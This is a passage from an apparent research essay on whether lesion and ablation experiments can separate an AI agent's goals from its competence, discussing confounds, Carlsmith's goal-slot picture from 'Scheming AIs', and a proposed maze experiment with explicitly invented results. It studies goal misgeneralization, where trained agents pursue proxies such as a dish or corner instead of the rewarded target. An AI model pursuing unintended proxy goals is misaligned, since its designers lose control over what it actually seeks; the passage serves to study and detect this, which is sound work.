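
- **Dose-response:** remove different shares of the weights and check whether the measure of interest falls in step with general ability.
- **Matched performance:** make a different lesion that reduces general ability by the same amount, and compare the two.

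The other lesions zeroed the weights that were especially important for one language, which mainly reduced predictions for native speakers of that language. General damage can't easily explain why different lesions harmed different languages most. However, these effects were smaller, and the English and French lesions each affected native speakers of both languages.

Matching performance requires a measure of general damage that favours neither function. For the CoinRun agent, reward would be a poor choice because it drops both when the agent stops pursuing the coin and when the agent can no longer jump.

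Even a score designed to measure selectivity can end up measuring general damage. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ablated components of language models one at a time and compared the damage to comprehension, x, with the damage to production, y. Comprehension meant preferring the correct word to a wrong one, and production meant writing the correct word. The obvious measure of selectivity is x − y, and the total damage is x + y. They are related as follows:

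cov(x − y, x + y) = var(x) − var(y)

If y varies much more than x, both their difference and their total mostly reflect y. In GPT-2, the largest damage to production was more than 100 times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of putting x and y on a common scale, but all three selectivity scores still correlated with total damage at between −0.88 and −0.97. The components that looked most selective were the ones whose ablation did the most damage overall.

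Using ranks instead of amounts removed this correlation but made the test too weak. A difference in ranks can't exceed 1, and the largest differences in randomly shuffled data already reached 0.96, so no component could stand out from chance.

General damage to a network can be mistaken for half of a double dissociation. It is more likely to look like a selective loss of competence than a selective loss of goals, because an agent's timing is easier to disrupt than its direction. A lesion so large that both goals and competence fail can also hide a real division between them.

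### How many units, and which ones?

Removing more units usually does more damage, so a fair comparison needs sets of the same size. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tested this in Mamba-2, a language model that keeps a compressed running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. The model's units are grouped into heads, and the units in each head share a gate, a number that controls how strongly each word or symbol changes the summary. In some heads, the gate responds especially strongly to the marker at the start of a text.

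Jiang and Zhang ablated these specialist heads and measured how much worse the model predicted the first eight words or word fragments. For comparison, they drew 30 random sets of the same size from the other heads. In the larger of two models, on one collection of texts, ablating the specialists raised the prediction error by 2.39 nats, and the random sets raised it by 0.13 on average. (An increase of one nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.)

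Group size affected the result for another set of heads, whose gates respond both to the start of a text and to new lines. Under one kind of ablation, these heads together had 4.8 to 6.4 times the effect of the specialists. But there were three to seven times as many of them, and the effect per head was about the same.

Ablating a random set of units, equal in number to the specialists, is not always a strong enough control. Jiang and Zhang asked models to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. Mamba-2 succeeded in all 30 attempts when intact, in none without its specialists, and in all 30 without a random set of the same size. An older design, Mamba-1, gave the same results. The researchers then ablated other units that were also highly active. Mamba-2 still succeeded, but Mamba-1 failed every time, so retrieval in Mamba-1 did not depend only on the specialists.

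Several sets can also have the same effect. Jiang and Zhang selected a second set of heads in Mamba-2 by overall activation. In the larger model, it shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the specialists. They ablated each set and then repeated the test without the shared heads. The table gives the increase in prediction error, in nats, beyond that from random sets:

| Heads ablated | Smaller model | Larger model |
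|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| Second set | 3.22 | 2.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | 0.82 |
| Second set without the shared heads | 2.01 | −0.16 |

In both models, ablating the second set did at least as much damage as ablating the specialists. The shared heads can't explain all of the damage, because in each model one of the last two rows still shows a substantial effect. Someone who had tried only one selection method would have thought they had found the heads responsible.

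Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting units in two different ways and then ablating the units found by only one method. This takes little effort, but it can't rule out a third set that nobody has looked for. If two sets both support an agent's goal, a lesion to either might change its choices, but neither would be the only goal component. If either set is sufficient alone, ablating them one at a time would leave the agent's choices unchanged, and the test would miss both.

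Ablating sets of unequal size can create a false double dissociation as well as a false label. If the supposed competence set is much larger than the supposed goal set, ablating it may impair skill just because this removes more of the network.

### Units that respond but don't matter

Researchers often look for a component by recording which units respond to something, but a unit's response doesn't show that the network uses that unit. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that in image-recognition networks, how selectively a unit responded to one kind of object poorly predicted how much the network depended on that unit.

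Jiang and Zhang found the specialist heads through their gates' response to the start of a text. When they interfered with that response but left the rest of each head working, the prediction error changed by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads mattered for prediction, but the response used to find them accounted for little of the effect.

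Interfering with the gates did not disable them completely, because the researchers left each gate's fixed setting in place. A stronger intervention might have done more damage.

Heads that respond to the same thing can also have different effects. In the larger model, ablating the specialists made predictions of new lines 7.42 nats worse than ablating random sets did. Ablating the heads that respond to both new lines and the start of a text did 5.79 nats less damage than ablating random sets. The gap was much smaller on a second collection of texts, where ablating the specialists did 1.57 nats more damage than ablating random sets, and ablating the heads that respond to both did 0.53 nats more.

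Selecting units by their response is most likely to hide a real double dissociation, because the experimenter ablates units that merely reflect the goal and misses those that control it. The remedy is to select units by their effect on behaviour and measure the damage on a different task, as Han, Andreas and colleagues did. But this method may also miss important units, because the rest of the network can compensate for their loss (self-repair) and make their effect seem small.

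### Directions that activate an unused pathway

When functions share units, experimenters have to change directions in the network's activity instead of single units. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this can create an illusion, because a direction may combine a unit that carries the right information but doesn't affect the output with one that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

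Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 2 when cheese is on the left and −2 when it is on the right, but no later layer uses unit 1. Unit 2 is always 0, but later layers would turn the agent left if it were positive and right if it were negative. The agent's normal choice depends on a different part of the network.

An experimenter studies the direction in which both units change together, and ablates it by subtracting their average from each:

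| | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| After ablation | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The ablation gives unit 2 a value it never normally has, which pushes the agent right when the cheese is on the left and left when it is on the right. The experimenter might conclude that they had found a direction for pursuing cheese, although neither unit influenced the agent's behaviour before the ablation. Activation patching has the same problem. Copying the average from a run with cheese on the left into a run with cheese on the right sets the units to (0, 2), and the agent turns left.

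The experimenter could expose this illusion by changing each unit separately, since neither has any effect alone, or by checking for values that do not occur in normal runs. But these checks can also reject good explanations. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's definition would count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the illusions Makelov found in practice came from how the experiments were set up. Ahmad and colleagues still describe the claim as contested.

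This kind of illusion can create a false double dissociation, because a flexible search might find one such direction for the goal and another for competence. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most.

### Scores that share a term

Ablation may also mislead because the measurements are flawed. Saldaña Ulloa tested whether damage to comprehension and damage to production go together in language models. Among lesions of similar overall severity, the two were correlated in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48. This looked like evidence that both abilities depend on the same mechanism.

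The two scores were:

comprehension = a − b

production = a − c

Here a, b and c are the log probabilities that the model gives to the correct word, a wrong alternative and the most probable word. Both scores contain a, so a lesion that lowers a by 2 and leaves b and c unchanged lowers both scores by 2, whether or not the abilities have anything else in common.

Changes in *a* alone explained 96% of the variation in the damage to production and 57% of the variation in the damage to comprehension. The correlation fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance, when Saldaña Ulloa compared only *b* and *c*, so Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim. But the corrected result doesn't show that the abilities are separate either, because *b* and *c* alone don't measure those abilities.

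An earlier version of the test ruled out half of a double dissociation by definition. Saldaña Ulloa looked for cases in which a model wrote the correct word but did not assign it a higher probability than a wrong one. A model that always writes the most probable word can't do this when both words are single items in its vocabulary, because the word it writes must be more probable than every alternative. Finding no such cases was therefore not evidence about how the model worked.

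When two scores share a term with the same sign, the term hides a real double dissociation because it makes both scores fall together. If the term has opposite signs in the two scores, it can create a false double dissociation. For example, a CoinRun agent can finish each attempt at either the coin or the end of the level, but not both. If an experimenter scored these as two separate abilities, a lesion that raised one score would often automatically lower the other. Scores with no common term avoid both errors, but they are difficult to construct when every score comes from the same few actions.

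### Better control than in brains

Neuroscientists can now switch chosen neurons on or off with light or drugs, but they still have less control than researchers who ablate an artificial neural network. Mace (2025) explains in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* that neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain circuit fixed while they change one part. If an animal's behaviour changes, the cause may be the part they targeted or another part's reaction to the intervention.

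In an artificial network, an experimenter can hold the other parts fixed. Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2-small's main heads and kept the backups at their values from the intact network. The model's performance then dropped sharply, which confirmed that the backups had been compensating.

Better tools help less with Mace's second problem, because several functions can fit the same result. In one series of experiments, researchers labelled cells that were active in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while mice explored a box. They then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice later froze in fear in the original box, where they had never been shocked. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the box.

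Mace counts at least six functions that would fit this result. The cells might store the whole memory or part of it, or point to a memory stored elsewhere. They might instead help the mouse tell similar memories apart or complete a memory from a fragment, or they might support another structure that does one of these things.

Bernier and colleagues narrowed the possibilities in 2017 by changing the task. Switching off the dentate gyrus during training prevented mice from learning to fear a place. Switching it off after training left their memory of the place intact, but affected how well some mice distinguished that place from a similar one. A more precise way of switching off the same cells would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, a more precise ablation of the maze network would not show whether the agent had stopped detecting the cheese or stopped being drawn to it.

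## Could goals and competence be inseparable?

An ablation experiment can find a division between goals and competence only if the network has one. Theorists disagree about whether trained networks have one, and some doubt that a goal is something inside a network.

### A goal slot and an engine

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith describes a picture that discussions of AI risk often assume, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine includes the AI's model of the world, its ability to reason about means and ends, and its other capabilities. If training changes the goal in the slot, the engine pursues the new goal just as well as the old one. This picture predicts a full double dissociation, because one lesion could alter the slot alone and another could damage only the engine.

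Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness and thinks it is an open question whether neural networks will have it. They might instead have messy goal-directedness, a mix of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. He treats the difference as a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, which suggests a general ability that they can apply to new goals. But a bond trader may rely on instincts that would fail in another market, and it is hard to say how much of such an instinct is goal and how much is skill.

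Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a compassionate animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be gentler with the animals and distracted by horror. Bob's compassion affects both his goals and how well he works, so a lesion that removed it would change his goals and make him better at the job.

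That would not be a clean dissociation, but it would not show that goals and competence are inseparable either. Carlsmith also mentions spies who work effectively for governments they despise. How much a person's values interfere with their work evidently varies, and a lesion might change an agent's goals while only slightly reducing its skill.

### A brain that trains itself

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain in a way that resembles the slot and the engine. The magazine Asterisk describes his theory. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, knows very little at birth and gradually learns to model the world and make plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows mostly innate rules and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem.

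Learned circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors connect the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem. Each one uses activity in the learning subsystem to predict something the steering subsystem is about to do. This would explain how a scientist can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, even though nothing in her hypothalamus represents colleagues.

Some evidence fits the theory. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if many special rules had evolved there. But these regions also regulate the body, which might require many cell types anyway. According to Asterisk, the theory's details are far from validated.

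Even if Byrnes is right, most of the goals the steering subsystem produces are learned, so it is not simply a goal slot. He makes a similar point about AI in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. In the kind of agent he discusses, programmers write the world model and the value function, which estimates future reward, as separate data structures. But the value function has to refer to concepts in the world model, so an agent can't value coins if its world model doesn't distinguish them from anything else.

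Damage to the value function could therefore leave the world model intact, but damaging the world model could destroy concepts that the agent's values depend on. Crude lesions might show only a single dissociation, even in an agent built with two components. To show the second dissociation, an experimenter would have to damage the agent's predictions about jumping without damaging its concept of a coin.

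In Byrnes's account, the link between bodily needs and plans is the closest thing to a goal slot. When a rat is short of salt, a learned circuit predicts which plans will lead to salt, and the brainstem makes those plans more attractive. A lesion to this link could change what the rat pursues without changing its knowledge of where the salt is.

### Can a system be competent without wanting anything?

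Some writers on AI safety argue that competence at long tasks and wanting things arise together. People building a bridge, for example, may find that a supplier has gone bankrupt or that the ground is softer than expected. To finish the bridge, they have to find a way around each problem and keep pursuing the same goal rather than switch to another project.

Long tasks require a system to keep returning to a target despite obstacles, which is also how something that wants the target would behave. If we define wanting by this behaviour rather than by feelings, succeeding at long tasks is nearly the same as wanting. A system could hardly become good at such tasks without starting to act as if it wanted things.

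This argument is convincing for long tasks, but it doesn't show that goals and competence share machinery. A competent system needs some target, but the argument doesn't require any particular one. Its proponents expect trained systems to pursue targets their designers didn't intend, so they accept that the same competence could serve different ends. A lesion that removed all of an agent's targets would ruin its performance on long tasks, but one that replaced a target with another might not. Experimenters looking for a goal component should therefore try to redirect the agent and not just make it aimless.

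### Is the goal inside the network?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They criticize a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in which a system is directed at an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimizing for that outcome. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is acting optimally. The measure gives this mouse a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get there.

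They also ask how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, anything yellow or relief from hunger. Even if an ablation stopped the mouse from approaching cheese, we wouldn't know which of these goals it had lost. Experimenters can narrow the list by offering white cheese and yellow toys, much as Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, but they can't test every possible description.

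Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about looking inside systems for goals, because two systems can pursue cheese through completely different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

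The experiment is weak evidence that goals and competence are inseparable. The networks only sorted points into two groups, so they never had to choose between outcomes. Their weights determined everything they did, so the information was in the weights, and the classifier's failure shows only that it couldn't extract it. Ablating copies of one network avoids the problem that different networks may work differently inside.

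A more serious possibility is that an agent can reach goals without representing them. Rajcic and Søgaard cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found that neurons in mice track progress through a task. If an agent relied only on such signals, ablation might not reveal a goal component, even though the agent reliably reached its goals.

There is some evidence that goal-directedness and competence differ in behaviour. Everitt and colleagues (2025) estimated language models' capabilities, then compared what the models did with the best they could have done given those capabilities. According to Arghal and colleagues, the resulting measure was distinct from performance and generalized across tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory deal with some of their puzzle cases. But the approach can't show whether the difference in behaviour comes from separate parts of the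 model.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour can't reveal an agent's goal without further assumptions. They start with a policy π, a rule for what the agent does in every situation, and try to split it into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action, and the planner turns those scores into a policy:

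p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent's policy into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into the policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases, so this split is close to the one between goals and competence. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

Suppose a CoinRun agent comes to a fork and goes left, towards a coin. At least three explanations fit:

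| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent seeker | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-rational avoider | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards are |

Watching the agent in more levels doesn't help. If the coin moves to the right, the seeker and the avoider both go right, and the habit can include a rule for that level too. In general, let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then:

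(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An agent that aims to avoid coins and is as bad as possible at it behaves exactly like one that aims to collect them and is good at it.

The obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by running one on the other, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy:

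K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

Anyone who has the policy can also produce all three explanations in the table with a little extra code. For the seeker, the code gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. Each of the three therefore satisfies:

K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c′

The constants c and c′ are small in any reasonable programming language, so all three explanations are about as simple as possible, and we can't use simplicity to rule out the avoider.

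Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the correct explanation of a human is probably more complex than these three, because it has to describe many biases in detail. This part of their argument is qualitative, and it may not apply to an artificial agent that searches efficiently for coins. The correct explanation of that agent might be as simple as any other, but its mirror image would be about equally simple.

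They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to value or how rationally they act. Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralization contains one, because p(τ | R) can't be calculated without specifying how an agent with reward function R would behave. Even with such an assumption, several reward functions may fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how ambiguous the reward function remains under several popular models of behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers another unknown, the agent's model of the world, which matters because a mistaken belief can look like a changed goal, as in Capgras delusion.

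### Do lesions escape the problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything about an agent's behaviour but doesn't look inside the agent. Lesions add new evidence. Suppose that ablating a few units makes the agent avoid the coin and head for the corner in thousands of different levels, and that it still gets past every obstacle. This would be strong evidence that the agent is more than a long list of habits, because it would be a remarkable coincidence for such a small lesion to change so many separate habits so consistently.

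It would not count against the avoider. If a lesion changes the seeker's reward function from R to R′, it changes the avoider's from −R to −R′. If it changes the seeker's planner from p to p′, it changes the avoider's from −p to −p′. The two still behave identically:

(−p)(−R′) = p(R′)

(−p′)(−R) = p′(R)

Recording activations doesn't resolve this either. A unit that becomes active near a coin might represent attraction to the coin, or an aversion that the rest of the network acts against.

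This ambiguity affects what we call the parts more than whether they are separate. The seeker and the avoider have the same two components in the same places, and differ only in which outcome the agent values. If we define a goal as whatever an agent chooses when several outcomes are within reach, we assume that agents don't systematically choose what they want least. That is reasonable, but it isn't an experimental result. Experimenters can also require a goal component to meet other conditions, such as changing more slowly than the agent's beliefs, but these are assumptions too.

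Interventions inside a network also depend on an assumption about how it stores information. To test whether a network represents its destination, researchers map its activations to the destination, change the destination through that map, and check that the output changes as expected. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like.

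One condition is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would have calculated from that input. Another condition is that the activations can be set to produce any possible output. Sutter and colleagues achieved a perfect score with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to name which of two people receives something, and the models couldn't do it, so the score came from the map.

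A search for a goal component could go wrong in the same way. Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only linear maps, such as the ones Saha and colleagues used to find subspaces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model uses a non-linear representation of a causal variable. Arghal and colleagues did find that GPT-OSS-20B encoded its rough map of the grid non-linearly. They didn't show that the model used the map, so this isn't a clear counterexample, but it suggests that a linear search might miss a destination.

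### One computation for both jobs

Some computations are useful both for choosing a goal and for reaching it. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by generating a target state and then trying to reach it. Most of them accepted every target they generated, including impossible ones, and behaved erratically while pursuing them. Zhao added a component that learned to estimate whether a target was reachable, which significantly improved several kinds of agent. Zhao took inspiration from the brain's system for evaluating beliefs, which is impaired in Capgras delusion according to the two-factor theory.

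To see what a lesion to this component might do, suppose an agent multiplies the value of each target by its estimated chance of reaching it, and pursues the target with the higher result:

| Target | Value | Chance of reaching it | Result when intact | Result after lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Coin | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4 |

The intact agent pursues the coin and gets it 90% of the time. The lesion fixes every estimate at 1, so the agent pursues the gem and gets it only 20% of the time. The lesion does not affect how much the agent values either target or how well it moves, but goals and competence look inseparable because both the agent's choice and its success rate have changed.

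An experimenter could find this out by making both targets easy to reach. If the chance of reaching each is 0.9, the intact agent compares 9 with 3.6 and pursues the gem. The damaged agent compares 10 with 4, also pursues the gem, and succeeds equally often.

This works less well for agents that reach distant targets in stages. Skipper, which Zhao helped develop, breaks a task into smaller ones. If a CoinRun agent worked this way, it might choose to reach a platform first and then the coin. Choosing the platform would be both part of its skill at getting the coin and a choice of goal. A lesion that made it choose unreachable platforms would impair its competence and spare its final goal, but an experimenter who studied only the next platform would see a change of goal.

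### Three possible outcomes

Goals and competence could have separate units, they could have separate directions in the activity of shared units, or they could have no separation at all. Ideal ablations would give different results in each case:

| Organization | Ablating sets of units | Ablating directions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Can change choice or success alone | Can change choice or success alone |
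| Separate subspaces in shared parts | Changes both | Can change choice or success alone |
| No separation | Changes both | Changes both |

Inseparability, the last row of the table, is the hardest result to establish. An experimenter might find no separation because the search missed it, or because the network separates goals and competence in a non-linear way. Allowing more complicated maps doesn't solve the problem, because Sutter and colleagues' proof implies that an experimenter could use them to find a separation in almost any network. Anyone who claims that goals and competence are inseparable therefore has to specify which kinds of map the experimenter tried.

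Finding that choice and success always change together would be stronger evidence that goals and competence are inseparable. An experimenter could make many lesions of different strengths in different places, then use state-trace analysis to check whether a single quantity could explain all the results.

### Why networks may differ

Whether goals and competence are separable probably depends on how a network was trained. The original CoinRun agent always had to go right, so it did not need to store its destination separately from its moves. If the destination had changed in every level and the agent had received it as an input, the agent would have needed the same jumps for many destinations. One set of skills for all of them would have been more efficient than a separate set for each. Carlsmith similarly expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about goals, and pressure to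 act quickly in a narrow range of environments to favour rules of thumb.

GPT-OSS-20B already has flexible skills of this kind. Arghal and colleagues reflected and rotated its grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no statistically significant change in its performance. But the prompt gave the goal's position, so the prompt itself may have been the closest thing to a goal slot. These results don't show whether the model has goals of its own that a lesion could change.

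Training can also make a network's parts easier or harder to find. As training progressed in the language models that Sutter and colleagues studied, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. A lesion study of a partly trained agent might therefore miss a separation that would be easy to find later.

The timing of a lesion within a single decision may also matter. Before GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about its next step, its activations contained more information about the grid's layout and later steps in its plan. Afterwards, they mostly contained information about the next move. An early lesion might affect information about the destination and spare information about the walls, but once the model has selected "left", that move already depends on both.

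## What experiment would separate them?

The best subject for such an experiment is an agent that pursues a proxy goal, because its preference shows when the proxy and the intended goal are in different places. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a mouse in a 13 × 13 maze containing cheese and a dish. Only the cheese earns a reward, but in most training mazes it is on the dish, so an agent that heads for the dish scores equally well in those mazes. The input marks the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which encourages the agent to rely on the dish. With standard training, agents reliably learned to go for the cheese only if the cheese and dish were apart in at least about 1% of the training mazes.

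The dish suits this experiment better than the top-right corner that Mini and colleagues' agent headed for, because an experimenter can remove the dish from the maze.

### Two measures and two lesions

To measure preference, the experimenter uses mazes in which both targets are equally far from a fork and equally easy to reach. Each maze also appears in mirror image, so that a habit of turning left can't be mistaken for a preference. The score is the share of choices that favour the dish.

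The experimenter measures competence in mazes with only one target, the dish in half of them and the cheese in the other half. The score is the share of mazes in which the agent reaches the target within 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, the limit that Arghal and colleagues set for their language model. Without a limit, an agent that wandered at random might eventually reach the target.

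The experimenter then ablates the supposed goal component in one copy of the network and the supposed competence component in another. Either component may be a set of units or a set of directions in the activity of shared units. Here are some invented results:

| Condition | Prefers the dish | Reaches a single target |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Goal lesion | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Competence lesion | 0.77 | 0.45 |

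The goal lesion removes the preference for the dish and hardly affects success. The competence lesion halves success and hardly affects the preference. This is a double dissociation, and it meets Shallice's stricter standard, because the preference is stronger after the competence lesion and success is higher after the goal lesion. On Saha and colleagues' index, it scores:

min(0.30, 0.50) − max(0.02, 0.03) = 0.27

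The small side effects could be due to chance. If each figure comes from 400 mazes, the fall in preference from 0.80 to 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the true fall could be from zero to about 0.09. The experimenter should decide beforehand how small a fall counts as sparing a function, for example less than 0.10. Making both lesions in a third copy of the network would provide the extra data point that state-trace analysis requires.

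Changes to these numbers can make the double dissociation disappear:

| Change | Goal lesion (preference, success) | Competence lesion (preference, success) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.45 | Double dissociation |
| Goal lesion also harms success | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.77, 0.45 | Only competence fails alone |
| Competence lesion also removes the preference | 0.50, 0.93 | 0.52, 0.45 | Only the preference changes alone |
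| Each lesion harms both | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.60 | No dissociation |

In the second row, navigation may simply be more fragile than preference. The result in the third row may be a measurement error, because a badly damaged agent can lose the ability to show a preference it still has. In the last row, the second lesion could be doing more of the same damage as the first.

### Reading a preference from an agent that can't navigate

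An agent that can't act can't show what it prefers. Suppose the experimenter had measured preference by counting how often the agent reached the dish. The intact agent would do so in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the mazes with two targets. After the competence lesion, the outcomes would be:

- dish: 0.77 × 0.45 = 35%
- cheese: 0.23 × 0.45 = 10%
- neither: 55%

The share of mazes that end at the dish falls by more than half, although the preference has barely changed.

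Counting failures separately helps. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and then had them choose between two objects. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. In the invented example, leaving out the failures gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or about 0.77 again.

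But this works only if the agent is equally likely to fail on either route. If the lesion leaves it with a 30% chance of reaching the dish and a 60% chance of reaching the cheese, the dish's share of successful trips falls to 0.63 even though the agent's preference hasn't changed. If the lesion stops the agent from reaching either one, the share can't be calculated because there are no successful trips.

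Measuring competence is easier, because an agent can show its skill while pursuing any target. If the goal lesion makes the agent prefer cheese, the experimenter can score how well it gets to the cheese. This doesn't work if the agent pursues nothing, like the mice that learned a maze without dopamine but did not use what they knew.

The experimenter should therefore measure preference from something that survives the competence lesion. The best candidate is the probabilities that the network gives to its possible moves at the first fork. With more invented numbers:

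| Condition | Towards dish | Towards cheese | Other moves | Preference for dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 |
| Competence lesion | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.77 |

The damaged agent makes many more useless moves, but it still favours the dish to much the same degree.

Even this first move takes some competence, because the agent has to know where each branch leads. The fork should therefore be easy, with the dish clearly on one side and the cheese on the other. The dead ends and long detours that test navigation should come later in the route.

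A lesion can also make the agent less certain about everything. In a network of this kind, the ratio of two moves' probabilities depends on the difference between their scores in the last layer. If a lesion halves all the scores, a preference of 0.80 falls to 0.67, which looks like a weaker goal. At forks with only one target, the same lesion would reduce the probability of a correct turn from 0.98 to 0.875. If the probabilities at both kinds of fork fall together in this way, the lesion has probably changed the network's gain rather than what the agent prefers.

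### Controls from the minimax-regret study

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had to distinguish a wrong goal from poor skill. They were comparing standard training with a method that repeatedly picks the mazes where the agent has the most regret:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

An agent that heads for the dish has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the method gives it more of those mazes. Agents trained this way were generally better at going for the cheese. But a low score in mazes where the cheese and dish are apart could mean either that an agent was going to the dish or that it was lost.

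To find out which, the researchers checked two other scores. The first was the agents' reward in mazes where the cheese was on the dish, and it was high for every training method. The second was how often agents reached the dish when it was apart from the cheese. Agents that did badly at getting the cheese did well at reaching the dish, so they had kept enough skill to pursue the wrong goal.

The first control can detect real incompetence. In another of their games, the agent collects keys to open chests. Agents trained only with many keys and few chests did not score highly when keys were scarce and chests plentiful.

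Both controls would improve the lesion experiment. Putting the cheese and the dish on the same square tests skill regardless of which one the agent prefers. In one-target mazes, an agent that no longer sought cheese would fail half the time and appear unskilled. A lesion that changed only the goal should leave success near 0.95 in the shared-square mazes.

How often the agent reaches the dish is a less useful measure after a competence lesion, because it depends on both preference and skill. It can show that the agent can still pursue the proxy, but a low score doesn't show that the agent has stopped preferring it.

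### Can the agent still tell the targets apart?

An agent whose goals don't favor either target would have a preference of 0.50, but so would an agent that can't tell a dish from a piece of cheese. The second agent could still reach 93% of single targets, because it would only have to detect that something was there. The one-target mazes therefore show that the agent can detect the targets, but not that it can tell them apart.

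The experimenter first checks what the lesioned agent still detects by training a probe to read the positions of the dish and the cheese from the intact agent's activity, then applying it to the lesioned agent's layers downstream of the lesion. If the probe still finds both objects and labels them correctly, the lesion has not just hidden them or made them look the same.

A probe that is too simple may miss information in the model's activity. On 11 × 11 grids, Arghal and colleagues' linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares correctly from their language model's activity, while a small non-linear network identified 75.7%. But a very powerful probe might work out the answer itself. Arghal and colleagues tested for this when they decoded the model's plans. If the decoders had been solving the mazes themselves, the largest should have done consistently better than the smaller ones, but it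 did not.

Successful decoding is still incomplete evidence, because information can survive without guiding choices, as covert recognition shows in people. Redirecting the agent is a stronger test.

### Changing the size and place of the lesion

The next check is to vary how much of the supposed goal component the experimenter ablates. With invented results:

| Share of goal units ablated | Prefers the dish | Reaches a single target |
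|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 100%, plus as many of the next-ranked units | 0.50 | 0.91 |

This tests whether preference and navigation depend on the same component, with preference failing after less damage. If they do, navigation should collapse as the component nears complete destruction. The last row controls for the possibility that only part of the component was found. The competence lesion needs the same test, with preference measured at the fork each time.

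The experimenter should then compare each lesion with random lesions of the same size, to rule out that any damage that large would have the same effect. If none of 100 random lesions lowers the preference as much as the goal lesion does, the probability of such an extreme result by chance is at most 1 in 101. This comparison matters most for the competence lesion, because navigation is easier to disrupt. Some of the comparison sets should also match the lesioned units in how active they are, as Jiang and Zhang's results suggest.

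### Restoring and redirecting the goal

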